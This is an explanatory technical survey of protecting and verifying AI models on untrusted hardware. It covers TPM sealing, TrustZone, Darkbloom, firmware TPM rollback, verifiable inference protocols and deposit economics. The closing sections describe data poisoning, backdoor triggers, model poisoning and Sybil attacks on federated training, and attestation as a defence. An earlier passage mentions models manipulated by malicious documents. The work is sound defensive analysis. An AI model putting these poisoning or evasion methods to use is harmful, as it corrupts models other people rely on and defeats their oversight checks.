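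A TPM can also seal data, which means encrypting it so that only the same TPM can decrypt it, and only under set conditions, such as a correct PIN or a register value that matches an approved start-up. If a vendor sealed the key to a model's weights this way, a thief who moved the storage chip to another computer would get only ciphertext.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing* (2025) describes a SecEdge product that encrypts an AI application and locks it to one device. A trusted program in a secure enclave later checks and decrypts the application and loads it into working memory. The group, which sets the TPM standard, claims that companies can make edge systems "capable of withstanding any tampering or attacks". But a TPM controls only when it releases a key, so something else has to protect the weights from the device's holder once they are in working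 memory.

### TrustZone and its small Secure World

Arm's TrustZone can provide some of that protection. It divides a processor into a Secure World, which holds keys and a little trusted code, and a Normal World, which runs the operating system and applications. Normal World software can call the Secure World only at fixed entry points and cannot read its memory.

TrustZone-M, the version of TrustZone for microcontrollers, gives a device a single Secure World that all its trusted code shares. A bug in one trusted program can therefore expose the keys that another relies on. The Secure World also has little memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a development board that reserves 64 kilobytes for it, but the paper's small image classifier needs 76 kilobytes. Earlier designs put only the model's sensitive layers in the Secure World, but the software that runs those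 layers has to go there too.

### A design for low-end devices

In June 2026, Kiri and colleagues published a design that is meant to hide the model from the device's holder while keeping the inference software outside the Secure World. It involves four parties and two adversaries, one who wants to steal the model and one who wants someone to accept a forged result.

| Party | Role | Can the model thief control it? | Can the result forger control it? |
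|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Supplies the model and the inference code, and sets a usage limit | No | No |
| Device | Runs the model | Yes, except what TrustZone protects | Yes, except what TrustZone protects |
| Model consumer | Gets the provider's permission and requests runs | Yes | Yes |
| Verifier | Checks results before anyone acts on them | Yes | No |

The protocol works as follows.

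1. The provider splits the model into a public and a private part, encrypts the private part and installs both on the device with the inference code. The Secure World receives the decryption key, the provider's public key and a hash that identifies this combination of code and model.
2. The consumer asks the provider for permission. The provider signs an authorisation that names the consumer's public key and a maximum number of runs, and the Secure World stores both.
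3. For each run, the consumer signs a single-use token containing the next value of a usage counter, any public settings and the identifying hash. The Secure World checks the signature, checks that the counter value is higher than the stored one, and checks that the consumer has not reached the limit. After the run it stores the new value, so the same token will not work again.
4. If the consumer asked for a proof, the Secure World signs a statement that covers the code, the counter value, the model's identity, the public settings and the output. The verifier checks the signature against the device's public key and compares each item with what it expects.

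Inference runs in an environment that Kiri and colleagues call Shangri-La, which relies on the Secure World's ability to change which memory is secure. Between runs, the Secure World marks the inference code and the decrypted layers as secure, so ordinary software cannot read them. For a run, it switches off interrupts, marks that memory as normal and starts the code. Because interrupts are off and the chip has only one core, no other software can run until the code finishes. The Secure World then erases the working data and marks the memory as secure again. The inference code runs with ordinary privileges, so a bug in it cannot expose the Secure World's keys.

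The Secure World signs a proof only after the code has run from start to finish. The verifier can therefore reject a result that is made up or comes from another device, a different model or an incomplete run. The verifier never needs the camera image or other sensor data, because the inference code reads the sensor directly.

Kiri and colleagues rely on the counter to show that a result is timely, and the verifier must get its current value from a trusted source such as the provider. But a counter establishes order and gives little evidence of time. The forger may control the consumer, so he could sign the next token early, collect a proof and hand it over hours later, when the verifier still expects that value. The verifier could prevent this by choosing a fresh random number to include in the public settings, which the signature also covers, if the inference code accepts one.

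The proof also cannot show what was in front of the sensor. In the demonstration, the board received images from a camera over a serial line, so someone holding the device could presumably connect a laptop to that line and send other images.

The holder gets little protection against the provider. Kiri and colleagues assume an honest provider, reasoning that it already has the model and gains nothing by attacking it. Yet the provider's code reads the sensor and can read and write all of the Normal World's memory. The holder can inspect that code in storage, but only in compiled form.

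#### Costs and exclusions

Inference took an average of 1,161.76 milliseconds over 100 runs, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than a comparison version in the Normal World. Signing the proof takes another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth of the inference time. Kiri and colleagues leave this out of the 0.07% because any device that signs its answers has the same delay. Approving a consumer takes 457 milliseconds and setting up a session takes 77, but neither happens on every run. These delays hardly matter for a sensor that reports once a minute. A device that has to respond to events within milliseconds could not use the design as it stands, because the design ignores interrupts for more than a second at a time.

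The design needs 1,523 lines of code in the Secure World, compared with 34,865 if the inference software ran there. The prototype treats only the model's last three layers as private, so anyone who copies the flash memory gets the rest, which is half of the model. A provider could encrypt the whole model, but this would use more working memory.

The usage limit is the only defence against model extraction, and the provider has to guess what limit is safe. Each device enforces its own limit, so a person with fifty devices could have fifty allowances unless the provider keeps track.

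Kiri and colleagues support their security claims with written arguments and one test for each attack they anticipated. The board blocked attempts to read the private layers and overwrite the code, and it rejected a replayed token, a request beyond the limit and a forged model identity. These tests show that the prototype works as its designers intended, but an attack by outsiders would give stronger evidence.

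The threat model allows the thief to copy the flash memory but excludes side channels, fault injection (disturbing the chip to cause errors), invasive changes to the hardware and denial of service. Kiri and colleagues call these attacks powerful against this class of device and leave them to separate countermeasures. Someone with a cheap board at home and plenty of time is well placed to try these attacks.

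### Darkbloom and the owner of the Mac

Eigen Labs' *Project Darkbloom* describes a research project that runs inference for much larger models on underused Macs. The person holding the device is a stranger with an administrator password, rather than the model's developer or the author of the prompt. Darkbloom's website offers language models with tens of billions of parameters at about half the usual price, and in September 2026 the service was still labelled a public alpha there.

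Each Mac holds an identity key in Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and Apple issues certificates confirming that the hardware is genuine. The inference program runs on the main processor, where macOS prevents debuggers from attaching to it and other software from reading its memory or inserting code into it. System Integrity Protection, a macOS feature that restricts even administrators, enforces these rules. An owner can turn it off only by restarting the Mac, which ends the inference program.

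In Darkbloom's July 2026 documentation, Eigen Labs claimed that the only remaining attack was to probe the memory chips inside the processor package, and compared this with the risk Apple accepts for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI requests. Apple keeps those servers in data centres it controls, whereas a Darkbloom Mac sits in its owner's home or office. The claim holds only if macOS has no flaw that would let an administrator read the program's memory.

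*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by a Ritual employee, makes three criticisms. First, the isolation comes from the operating system rather than hardware memory encryption, so it is roughly as strong as a hardened Linux container, a software boundary that attackers sometimes break. Second, Eigen Labs runs the central coordinator that assigns the work. Third, the source code is proprietary, and the repository contains a draft patent application.

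Eigen Labs later conceded much of the first two points in its documentation, though it is unclear whether the criticism prompted this. By November 2026, Darkbloom's security page stated that the protections do not make the Mac's owner "cryptographically unable to read the process". It also stated that requests are not end-to-end encrypted, because the coordinator decrypts each one in memory to route and bill it. In September, the website had promised that the coordinator could not read the traffic it routed. Eigen Labs runs the coordinator in a confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud and says it does not log prompts or replies.

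Users cannot fully check a Mac for themselves either, because the coordinator publishes the result of its check on each machine but not Apple's original certificates. They have to trust Eigen Labs to report the result honestly, much as Targon's customers have to trust Targon.

Darkbloom and the server designs therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. Server TEEs block the administrator but were broken by the cheap physical attacks of 2025. A Mac's memory is much harder to tap than a server's plug-in modules because Apple puts it inside the processor package. But an owner who learned of a suitable macOS flaw could read prompts without special equipment, and the same method would probably work on every Mac running that version of macOS. For non-sensitive prompts, the lower price may justify the risk.

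### Microsoft's guidance for customer-owned machines

Companies that run models on their own premises have more control over the building than a volunteer network does, but they have to do the checking that a cloud provider would otherwise do. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, from September 2026, recommends releasing weights, keys or data to a machine only with both attestation and provenance, which is evidence of where the model and other components came from and what system built them.

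A verifier needs evidence about both the machine and the model, because an approved machine can load a poisoned model and a genuine model can run on a compromised machine. Microsoft recommends that the verifier also demand evidence about the computers that build the software, and continue back along the chain until it reaches hardware it accepts. The model's publisher, the customer and the company that installs the system can each use this evidence, so the guidance takes the customer's interests into account more than the low-end design does.

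Attestation cannot show whether a malicious document has manipulated the model, so Microsoft also recommends a mediator, an ordinary program outside the model that decides which of the model's requested actions to allow. The mediator limits the details of each action and how often the model can take it, and it holds the passwords the model would otherwise need. Allowed actions can still do damage, so Microsoft wants independent approval or a physical interlock for irreversible ones.

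Microsoft treats each release of an asset as a renewable lease, which lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The lease has the same limit as Targon's 72-minute recheck. Disconnected devices are harder to handle because they cannot receive a revocation. Microsoft's design has them verify and enforce the rules locally, and postpone risky operations if the hardware cannot supply acceptable evidence.

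A lease on a disconnected device works only if the device can track how much of the lease has run out and its holder cannot roll back that record. The guidance states this principle but names no mechanism. The same requirement applies to the usage counter in Kiri and colleagues' design.

### Rolling back a firmware TPM

Personal computers already depend on a record that must survive restarts, the TPM's count of wrong PIN guesses. This count allows a Windows PIN to have as few as four digits. By default, the TPM locks after 32 failures and then allows about one more attempt every ten minutes, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take up to 69 days.

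A TPM on a separate chip keeps the count in its own memory, but an attacker can read the signals on the wires between it and the processor. Most modern PCs therefore use a firmware TPM, which runs inside the processor. It has no permanent memory of its own, so it stores its records, encrypted and protected against alteration, in a flash chip on the circuit board.

Encryption does not show whether a record is current, because an old copy was also valid once. The firmware TPM therefore needs the freshness guarantee that Intel's original SGX gave working memory, but for data that survives a loss of power. Many newer PCs rely on a counter inside the flash chip that should only increase, and the processor compares it with the stored records at start-up.

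*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Berlin, is the first practical security analysis of these counters in PCs on sale. With physical access and cheap equipment, the researchers restored old TPM records on locked, encrypted laptops without the computer detecting it. One weakness was in flash chips from Winbond, the largest maker of this type of chip, and the other was in AMD's processors, which did not check that the counter had gone up. Two AMD desktops without such a flash chip accepted old records outright.

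Each rollback gave the attacker a new set of guesses. The worst-case time to find a four-digit Windows Hello PIN fell from 69 days to 40 hours. A six-digit start-up PIN for BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, would take 20 days instead of 19 years. The demonstrations tried 236 PINs each, so these times are extrapolated from measured guessing speeds, but the arithmetic is simple and the rollbacks worked on real machines.

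The results count against the claim that a device can always protect its own counters, and against the Trusted Computing Group's promise of resistance to any tampering, but they do not show that every design fails. The Intel computers that Werling and colleagues tested all rejected a plain copy of old records, though one, a laptop with a Winbond chip, was still vulnerable through a weakness in that chip. On Intel machines without the special flash chip, the older protection, probably a counter inside Intel's own hardware, withstood the simple attack. Werling and colleagues suggest that Intel return to this older protection.

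The experiments also involved PINs, not AI models. Restoring old records undoes whatever the device had counted, which could include model runs or the time left on a lease, but does not by itself reveal a sealed key or forge a measurement. Werling and colleagues did not test SecEdge's firmware TPM or the low-end design's board, which has flash memory inside the microcontroller and so lacks the exposed connection. A vendor that enforces usage limits on a larger device would need to know where the counter is stored and who can access it.

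Winbond first heard from the researchers in January 2025. It has since said that its engineers are evaluating the problem, possibly including a redesigned chip, but has given no date. Microsoft rated the Windows Hello attack as moderate and declined to issue an immediate fix, but agreed to raise the recommended minimum PIN length from four digits to six. That would lengthen the worst-case attack time from 40 hours to 168 days but would not restore freshness. Microsoft is handling the BitLocker report separately.

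AMD had made no commitments when the researchers finished their paper. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports in *Откат чипа флеш-памяти сдвинул худший перебор 6-значного PIN BitLocker с 19 лет* that AMD now plans patches between November 2026 and February 2027, while Intel maintains that the work demonstrated no vulnerability in its components and refers customers to PC makers. The researchers told AMD about the two desktops only in November 2026, so these patches may not cover them. AMD's fix also depends on freshness, because an attacker could reinstall the flawed firmware and repeat the rollback unless the processor permanently records that it must refuse the older version.

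## Protocols that check the output instead of the hardware

Attestation gives a user evidence about the machine behind an answer. A network can instead check the answer itself, which makes the operator's chip, firmware and building matter much less. The typical cheat is to charge for a large model and run a small one, though altering replies can do more damage. A verifier can catch either by repeating the computation, inspecting randomly chosen parts of it, or requiring a mathematical proof that the operator ran it correctly. These methods protect the integrity of outputs, but none stops an operator from reading the prompt.

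Scoring replies for quality would be cheaper, but it is easy to fool. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with the small judge model that such a scheme relies on. The judge scored its replies 0.89 and those of an honestly run 70-billion-parameter model 0.91, while human evaluation scored them 0.52 and 0.88. The small model cost a ninth as much to run, so a dishonest provider could keep most of the fee. Chan and colleagues work at DGrid AI, a decentralised AI company, and were promoting a rival design.

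### Re-execution and disputes

Repeating every computation would at least double the computing required. Optimistic protocols therefore accept a result provisionally and repeat the work only if someone objects. The operator locks up a deposit and posts the result, which opens a dispute window that typically lasts seven days, according to Chan and colleagues.

If someone objects, a judge has to decide who is right. On a blockchain the natural judge is a smart contract, a program that all the blockchain's computers run. A smart contract is far too slow to rerun a language model, but Allen and colleagues describe how it can still settle the dispute.

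1. During the computation, each side records a hash of its memory after every step. It then submits a single hash that commits it to the whole record.
2. The contract requests both sides' memory state at the halfway point, with proof that it matches the commitment.
3. If the two states agree, the error lies in the second half. If they differ, it lies in the first. The contract repeats the search in that half.
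4. Eventually one step remains, where both sides agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The contract performs that step, and the side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

Each round halves the number of steps left to search, so a computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. Keeping the record means updating hashes at every write to memory, which is too slow for AI workloads. Newer protocols such as Verde search through larger blocks instead, such as whole matrix multiplications. The referee must then be powerful enough to repeat a whole block, which rules out an ordinary smart contract.

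All these protocols also need two honest machines to get the same result, and on GPUs they often don't.

### How EigenAI makes GPU results repeatable

EigenAI is an inference platform from Eigen Labs, the company behind Darkbloom. Its verifiers rerun the whole request and compare the outputs byte by byte, so any difference would make an honest operator appear to have cheated.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which they finish can change between runs. The batch size, the version of the mathematics library and the generation of the chip also affect rounding. The differences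 are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform fixes everything that could change the rounding. Each request specifies the GPU type, the driver version, the software's hash and the random seed. Eigen Labs wrote its own matrix-multiplication routines, which give each thread a fixed share of the work and add the partial sums in a fixed order. Operators must also switch on error-correcting memory, because faulty memory caused mismatches during testing.

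The team ran 1,000 test prompts on two servers with H100 GPUs and hashed each prompt together with its output tokens and the model's raw scores. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. Outputs also stayed the same when the team varied the batch size by 20% or ran other jobs on the same GPU. But no outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, so verifiers need the same type of GPU as the operator. Using repeatable routines made inference about 1.8% slower.

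These figures measure whether a result is repeatable, not whether the model's answer is true. Two servers are a small sample, and the company that sells the service ran the tests. The 1.8% also excludes the overhead of a challenge, which the paper never reports despite a stated plan to evaluate it.

TAO, another protocol that Allen and colleagues discuss, lets different GPUs check each other's results. It measures how much each operation normally varies between devices and accepts differences within that range. Networks can then mix hardware, but an operator might be able to use the permitted variation to influence a close choice between tokens.

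### EigenAI's verifiers and the deposit at risk

After running a request, the operator encrypts the request and reply, publishes the ciphertext on a storage network and signs a receipt containing hashes of both. During the dispute window, anyone can file a full challenge or ask for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun the request but cannot punish anyone.

A full challenge goes to a committee of verifiers, selected in proportion to their deposits. Each member starts the approved software in a TEE, obtains the decryption key, reruns the request and votes on whether its output is identical to the operator's. If fewer than two-thirds of the votes support the operator, the protocol slashes the operator's deposit and replaces the disputed output with the committee's majority answer. The challenger and the verifiers share part of the slashed money. The deposits come through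 EigenLayer, which lets people who have already deposited ether to secure Ethereum pledge the same ether as a guarantee for other services.

Alves and colleagues emphasise that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but a committee vote decides the outcome. An operator needs two-thirds of the votes, so slightly more than a third of the committee can take an honest operator's deposit. They assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of all deposits, but a small committee can by chance have a larger dishonest share. If dishonest verifiers hold 20% of the deposits and the protocol draws 20 members at random, there is about a 9% chance that seven or more are dishonest, which is enough to take the operator's deposit. A larger committee is safer, but every extra member has to run the model again.

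Third parties see only ciphertext and cannot tell when a reply is wrong, so most suspicions will have to come from the user or from light audits. The paper's privacy claims are also inconsistent. It states that operators never see prompts or replies in the clear, but the operator runs the model and encrypts the reply. The claim could hold if the operator ran the model inside a TEE, but the design requires TEEs only for verifiers.

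### Random checks

A network can also check a random sample of requests without waiting for an objection. If it checks 1% of them, an operator who cheats 100 times has a 63% chance of getting caught at least once, and one who cheats 500 times has a 99% chance.

The operator must not know in advance what the verifier will check. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes auditing selected layers of a model, points out that an operator who knows a fixed list of layers can tamper with the others. In its design, the operator publishes a commitment to the computation before the verifier draws the layers at random.

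Other protocols check a random path through the neural network. The operator commits to the activations (the values that the neurons produce) during a request. The verifier picks a random output neuron and follows a path back to the input, checking at each layer that the activations and weights are consistent with each other and match the commitments. The check takes milliseconds. It works because a substitute model that behaves differently will also have different activations. An operator who fabricates the activations, or changes only a few of them, is harder to catch, and Allen and colleagues describe full security against such an operator as an open problem.

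### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check an output without rerunning the model or choosing a sample. The operator commits to the weights, expresses the inference as a very large system of equations over whole numbers, and computes a proof that the prompt, weights and reply satisfy all of them. A false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. If the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so that the weights can stay secret, it is a zero-knowledge proof, though people in the blockchain world often use that name for any short proof of a computation.

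Alves and colleagues wrote early in 2026 that such proofs took minutes to hours for a language model. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, a general-purpose tool for building them, ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine at a model width of 512, narrower than GPT-2's.

Specialised systems have since improved on this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a program from MoonMath.ai that proves a request of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The table compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, the earlier zkLLM, and the sampled-path method. The figures for zkLLM and the sampled-path method come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Those for FlashProve come from Solberg, whose system competes with it.

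| System | Test | Operator's extra time | Size of the evidence | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
| Sampled path | Compared with zkLLM | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | About 3.4 megabytes | 12 milliseconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 mebibytes | 19 seconds on one processor core |
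| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens, 24 requests at a time | About 9 seconds per request on average | 18.8 megabytes | Not stated |

Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million. Chan and colleagues priced ordinary inference with a 70-billion-parameter model at $0.90 per million. A user might well pay the difference for a ruling that moves a large sum of money, but probably not for a chatbot.

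The proof also covers a slightly different model. Because proofs work on whole numbers, Solberg replaced the model's floating-point arithmetic with an exact integer version. On a standard text sample, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

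Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so he recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg it checks only one token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks whether the operator sampled tokens honestly or cut the reply short.

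### A TEE backed by random proofs

Chan and colleagues combine trusted hardware with occasional proofs because they regard attestation as "valid but not infallible". In Optimistic TEE-Rollups, the user encrypts a query for a TEE, which runs the model and returns the reply with a quote containing hashes of the query and reply. The user can act on the reply within about half a second. The protocol then requires a cryptographic proof from the operator in about 1% of cases, chosen at random. Other participants can also recompute a reply and open a dispute, which the protocol narrows to one layer of the model and then to one matrix multiplication. An operator who fails either check loses the deposit.

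An operator who has stolen a chip's signing key could attach a genuine-looking quote to a false reply, but could not produce a valid proof for that reply. The random checks therefore still protect integrity if the hardware fails. They do not protect confidentiality, because the user has already sent the query to the broken TEE.

Chan and colleagues claim an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of $0.07 per query, based on simulations rather than a running network. Those figures don't fit a 1% chance that each reply requires a proof. By their own estimates, a proof takes more than 1,200 seconds and costs $45 to verify on the blockchain, so proving 1% of replies would add more than 12 seconds and $0.45 to the average query.

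The paper's algorithm makes one random decision per batch of replies and, if it selects the batch, demands a proof for just one reply in it. This may explain the claim, since with batches of 100 the average cost of verifying proofs falls below half a cent per query. But the chance that the operator has to prove any particular reply also falls, to 1 in 10,000.

Other participants are supposed to close this gap by raising objections. But the protocol encrypts queries so that only the TEE can read them, and the paper does not explain how anyone else could recompute the replies. For private queries, the random proofs may be the only check.

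### When a deposit deters cheating

Whether 1 in 10,000 is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain and lose. Let g be the gain from an undetected cheat, S the deposit, and c the probability that an honest check catches it. If a caught cheat earns nothing and loses the whole deposit, the expected profit is

(1 − c) · g − c · S,

which is negative when c > g/(g + S). Alves and colleagues use the same formula. If an operator saves one cent by running a cheaper model and has deposited $100, the threshold is 0.01/100.01, or about 0.01%. One check in 10,000 would just about do.

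Many networks confiscate only part of the deposit. If they take 20%, an operator caught cheating loses $20, and the threshold rises to about 0.05%. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, add that an operator repeatedly chooses whether to cheat. Each partial penalty shrinks the deposit, which makes the next penalty smaller, while the saving from cheating stays the same. They estimate that an operator on EigenAI could earn 5.4–8.2% more by always cheating than by staying honest.

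That estimate assumes deposits and checks that only just satisfy the one-time condition. With a 1% check rate, confiscation of 20% of the deposit and a 95% chance that the operator stays in business from one day to the next, Shang and colleagues calculate that raising the expected penalty by 3.8% would remove the profit. The required increase grows the longer operators stay. In their model, where the network punishes a cheat immediately, confiscating the full deposit removes the problem.

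A dispute window delays the punishment, and an operator can lose the same deposit only once. Suppose the operator in the one-cent example sends 100,000 false replies before the first dispute ends. At a check rate of 1 in 10,000, the network will almost certainly catch at least one and take the $100 deposit, but the gains from the rest, if the operator keeps them, come to nearly $1,000. The network can prevent this by withholding payment until the window closes, or by requiring a deposit that exceeds the possible gain from all unsettled replies.

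#### Gains outside the protocol

The formula works only if g includes everything the operator could gain. Alves and colleagues list prediction markets, where people bet on events, among the main uses for EigenAI. If a false ruling by the model would win someone a $1 million bet, then with a $100 deposit the network would have to check 99.99% of rulings. With a $10 million deposit, it would still have to check about 9%. An outsider who placed the bet can bribe an operator to send the false ruling, and so gain an insider's powers.

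Chan and colleagues suggest adjusting the checks to the value at stake, with a proof for every $1,000 trade and none for a one-cent query. This works if the network can determine what a reply is worth to everyone who might profit from it.

An operator can copy a prompt and still run the right model. The reply is then correct and therefore passes re-execution, sampling and proof checks. The probability of detection is zero, so the expected profit is g however large the deposit. A deposit could deter the theft only if someone could later trace the leak to that operator and prove it.

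#### Verifiers who collude or stop checking

Only honest checks count towards c. If a cheating operator's accomplices carry out half of the checks, the effective rate halves. If they control two-thirds of an EigenAI committee, they can approve any output, so the deposit no longer deters cheating. As a last resort, Alves and colleagues propose that EigenLayer's depositors coordinate to split the blockchain and reverse the decision. This depends on people noticing the fraud and organising a response, and by then money may have moved elsewhere because of the false ruling. Shang and colleagues' basic model assumes an honest verifier.

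Verifiers may also stop checking even if no one colludes. EigenAI pays them for full challenges out of slashed deposits, so they earn nothing from these challenges if operators behave well. The paper proposes small bounties for light audits, paid from usage fees.

### More operators, fewer errors and more leaks

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that these checks improve as more operators join, but secrets become easier to leak. If ten operators all hold a secret and each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a leak is about 40%.

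For everyday requests, Zhang and colleagues' split-model design for Nesa gives each piece of the model to more than one node so that they can compare results. Each extra copy makes errors easier to spot but also gives another operator access to the same data.

A network can reduce leaks by splitting the secret. In the standard scheme, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, a dealer draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each operator one point on it. The dealer can choose the type of curve so that any six points determine it, while five reveal nothing about where it crosses the axis. With ten operators, an attacker then needs at least six corrupt ones. The chance of that is

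Σ C(10, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 10,

or about 3 in a million. The network pays for this in availability, since five missing operators can block access to the secret.

EigenAI splits its decryption key among several key servers, but this protects the key only while the shares stay separate. Each verifier reassembles the key inside its own TEE, so an attacker who can forge a quote might obtain the whole key from the servers and decrypt every published request encrypted with it. EigenAI changes the key periodically to limit the damage.

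In secure multi-party computation, operators compute on their shares of the secret data without reassembling it, and combine only the shares of the result. To add two secret numbers, each operator just adds its own shares. Multiplying them generally requires the operators to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications per token. These messages make systems such as PUMA slow. The delay grows with the distance between operators, so spreading them around the world to avoid relying on one country or company makes the computation even slower.

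All these probabilities assume that operators are corrupted independently, but real operators may share a cloud provider, a flawed chip or a government. The table keeps each operator's chance of corruption at 5% and varies how much of that chance comes from a shared cause that corrupts all ten at once.

| Event | Independent operators | 1% chance of a shared cause | Operators always fail together |
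|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are corrupt and can agree on a wrong answer | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 1% | 5% |
| At least one is corrupt and can leak a secret all ten hold | About 40% | About 34% | 5% |
| At least six are corrupt and can rebuild a split secret | About 3 in a million | About 1% | 5% |

A 1% chance of a shared cause of corruption makes a wrong unanimous answer about 100 billion times more likely and the theft of a split secret more than 3,000 times more likely. The risk to an unsplit secret falls slightly, because corruption is more likely to affect several operators at once. Beyond the first handful, choosing operators with different clouds, chip makers and governments protects integrity and split secrets more than adding operators who share the same weaknesses.

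## Experiments with malicious participants in shared training

A verifier who repeats an inference request starts from the same prompt as the operator, but in shared training each participant supplies the input as well as the computation. A participant can run the approved training program inside a genuine TEE on falsified data, and the TEE will still issue a valid quote. Training is therefore the hardest case for hardware guarantees. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues point out that the server cannot inspect the data for tampering because the participants do not share it.

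### Attacks by participants

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples. Lyu and colleagues describe an attacker who relabels every handwritten 1 as a 7, so that the model learns to confuse them. In a backdoor attack, which is harder to notice, the attacker adds a small mark to some images and gives them a false label. The finished model behaves normally until someone shows it an image with that mark.

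In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly. This is more powerful than data poisoning because the attacker can choose the update's direction and size, and a single round may be enough to plant a backdoor. A Sybil attacker strengthens either attack by sending updates from many accounts.

Participants can also try to learn about other people's data. Anyone who keeps successive copies of the shared model can subtract one from the next, remove their own contribution and obtain the combined update of everyone else. In a language model, this can reveal which words the others' texts contained, because the weights that represent a word get a direct training signal only when that word appears. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) shows that when a model's layers are split among machines, a machine holding some of them can reconstruct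 private training data from the values that pass through it, without disrupting the training.

| Attack | Does attesting the participant's training program stop it? |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | No. The approved program runs correctly on false data |
| Altered updates | Yes, if the TEE signs the update and nobody can forge the signature |
| Sybil accounts | Partly. The network can demand a genuine chip for each account, but an attacker can buy more chips |
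| Inferring others' data | No, unless the TEE also hides the shared model from the machine's owner |

A network could make data poisoning harder by having the protected program read the sensor directly, as in Kiri and colleagues' design, though the owner could still place a false scene in front of the sensor.

### Robust aggregation

The server's other defence is to combine the updates in a way that limits the effect of false ones. Federated learning normally takes the mean of the updates, which one compromised participant can move to any value, as Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*.

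Suppose five participants each propose a change to one weight. Four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the fifth sends −100. The mean of all five values is −19.16, while the mean of the honest four is 1.05. A liar who knew the other four values could produce any mean X by sending 5X − 4.2. The median, the middle value of the five, is 1.0. If the participant with 1.2 also lies and sends −100, the median is 0.9, which is still an honest value. With three liars, the median can be a dishonest value.

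Robust aggregation rules apply this idea to whole updates, which may contain billions of numbers. Researchers proposed the best-known ones in 2017 and 2018.

| Rule | How it combines updates | Liars it tolerates among n participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages everything | None |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | Drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight, then averages the rest | Up to the share dropped from each end, which must be below half |
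| Krum | Keeps the single update that lies closest to its neighbours | At most (n − 3)/2, just under half |
| Bulyan | Uses a rule such as Krum to select several updates, then trims and averages them | At most (n − 3)/4, just under a quarter |

These limits are on the number of malicious accounts, so a Sybil attacker with enough accounts can exceed any of them. They also assume that honest updates resemble one another. If the four honest participants have very different data and send 0, 0.5, 3 and 4, their median is 1.75. One malicious participant can pull it down to 0.5 or up to 3 by sending an extreme value.

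Real participants often have very different data. *Vision Paper* (2026) gives the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who injects medical misinformation. Both can produce the same update, so no rule based only on updates can tell them apart. The paper suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted participants, but notes that this makes attacks harder without preventing them.

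Later attackers exploited this room for variation. ALIE, a 2019 attack, keeps false values within the normal spread of honest ones so they do not look like outliers. The early rules were also designed to keep training on course when someone tries to wreck it, but in 2020 Lyu, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested them against backdoors.

### Testing an attested training client

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these rules with attestation of the participants. Its system adds monitoring code to the training program. A recorder inside TrustZone's Secure World logs the order of the program's steps and monitors the data, weights and gradients (the values used to adjust the weights). At the end of each round, the TEE signs the log, the update and the server's nonce. The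 server checks the log against the expected sequence and discards the update if they differ.

The experiments simulated 100 participants training image classifiers for 30 rounds. The attackers either redirected the program to a malicious training step or replaced the honest update with a false one. In eight tests of backdoor attacks, the backdoor worked on 8–71% of marked images under plain averaging, which has no defence. The robust rules generally did worse, with rates of 98–100% under Krum, 66–95% under Bulyan, 44–93% under the median and 36–80% under the trimmed mean. FLTrust, a later rule that compares updates with one the server computes from its own clean data, kept the rate at 50% or less. Attestation reduced it to zero in every test.

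Krum probably did poorly because the team used attacks written to defeat it, and because it keeps only one update per round, so an attacker whose update is chosen controls the whole round. The zero for attestation follows almost directly from the design, because the server rejects everyone who tampers with the program and the test included no other kind of attacker.

The paper claims to mitigate data poisoning too, but the recorder protects the dataset only from the moment the program loads it. It stops an intruder who swaps the data during training but would not detect a participant who falsifies the data beforehand. The threat model covers attackers who exploit software flaws but not those who tamper with the hardware.

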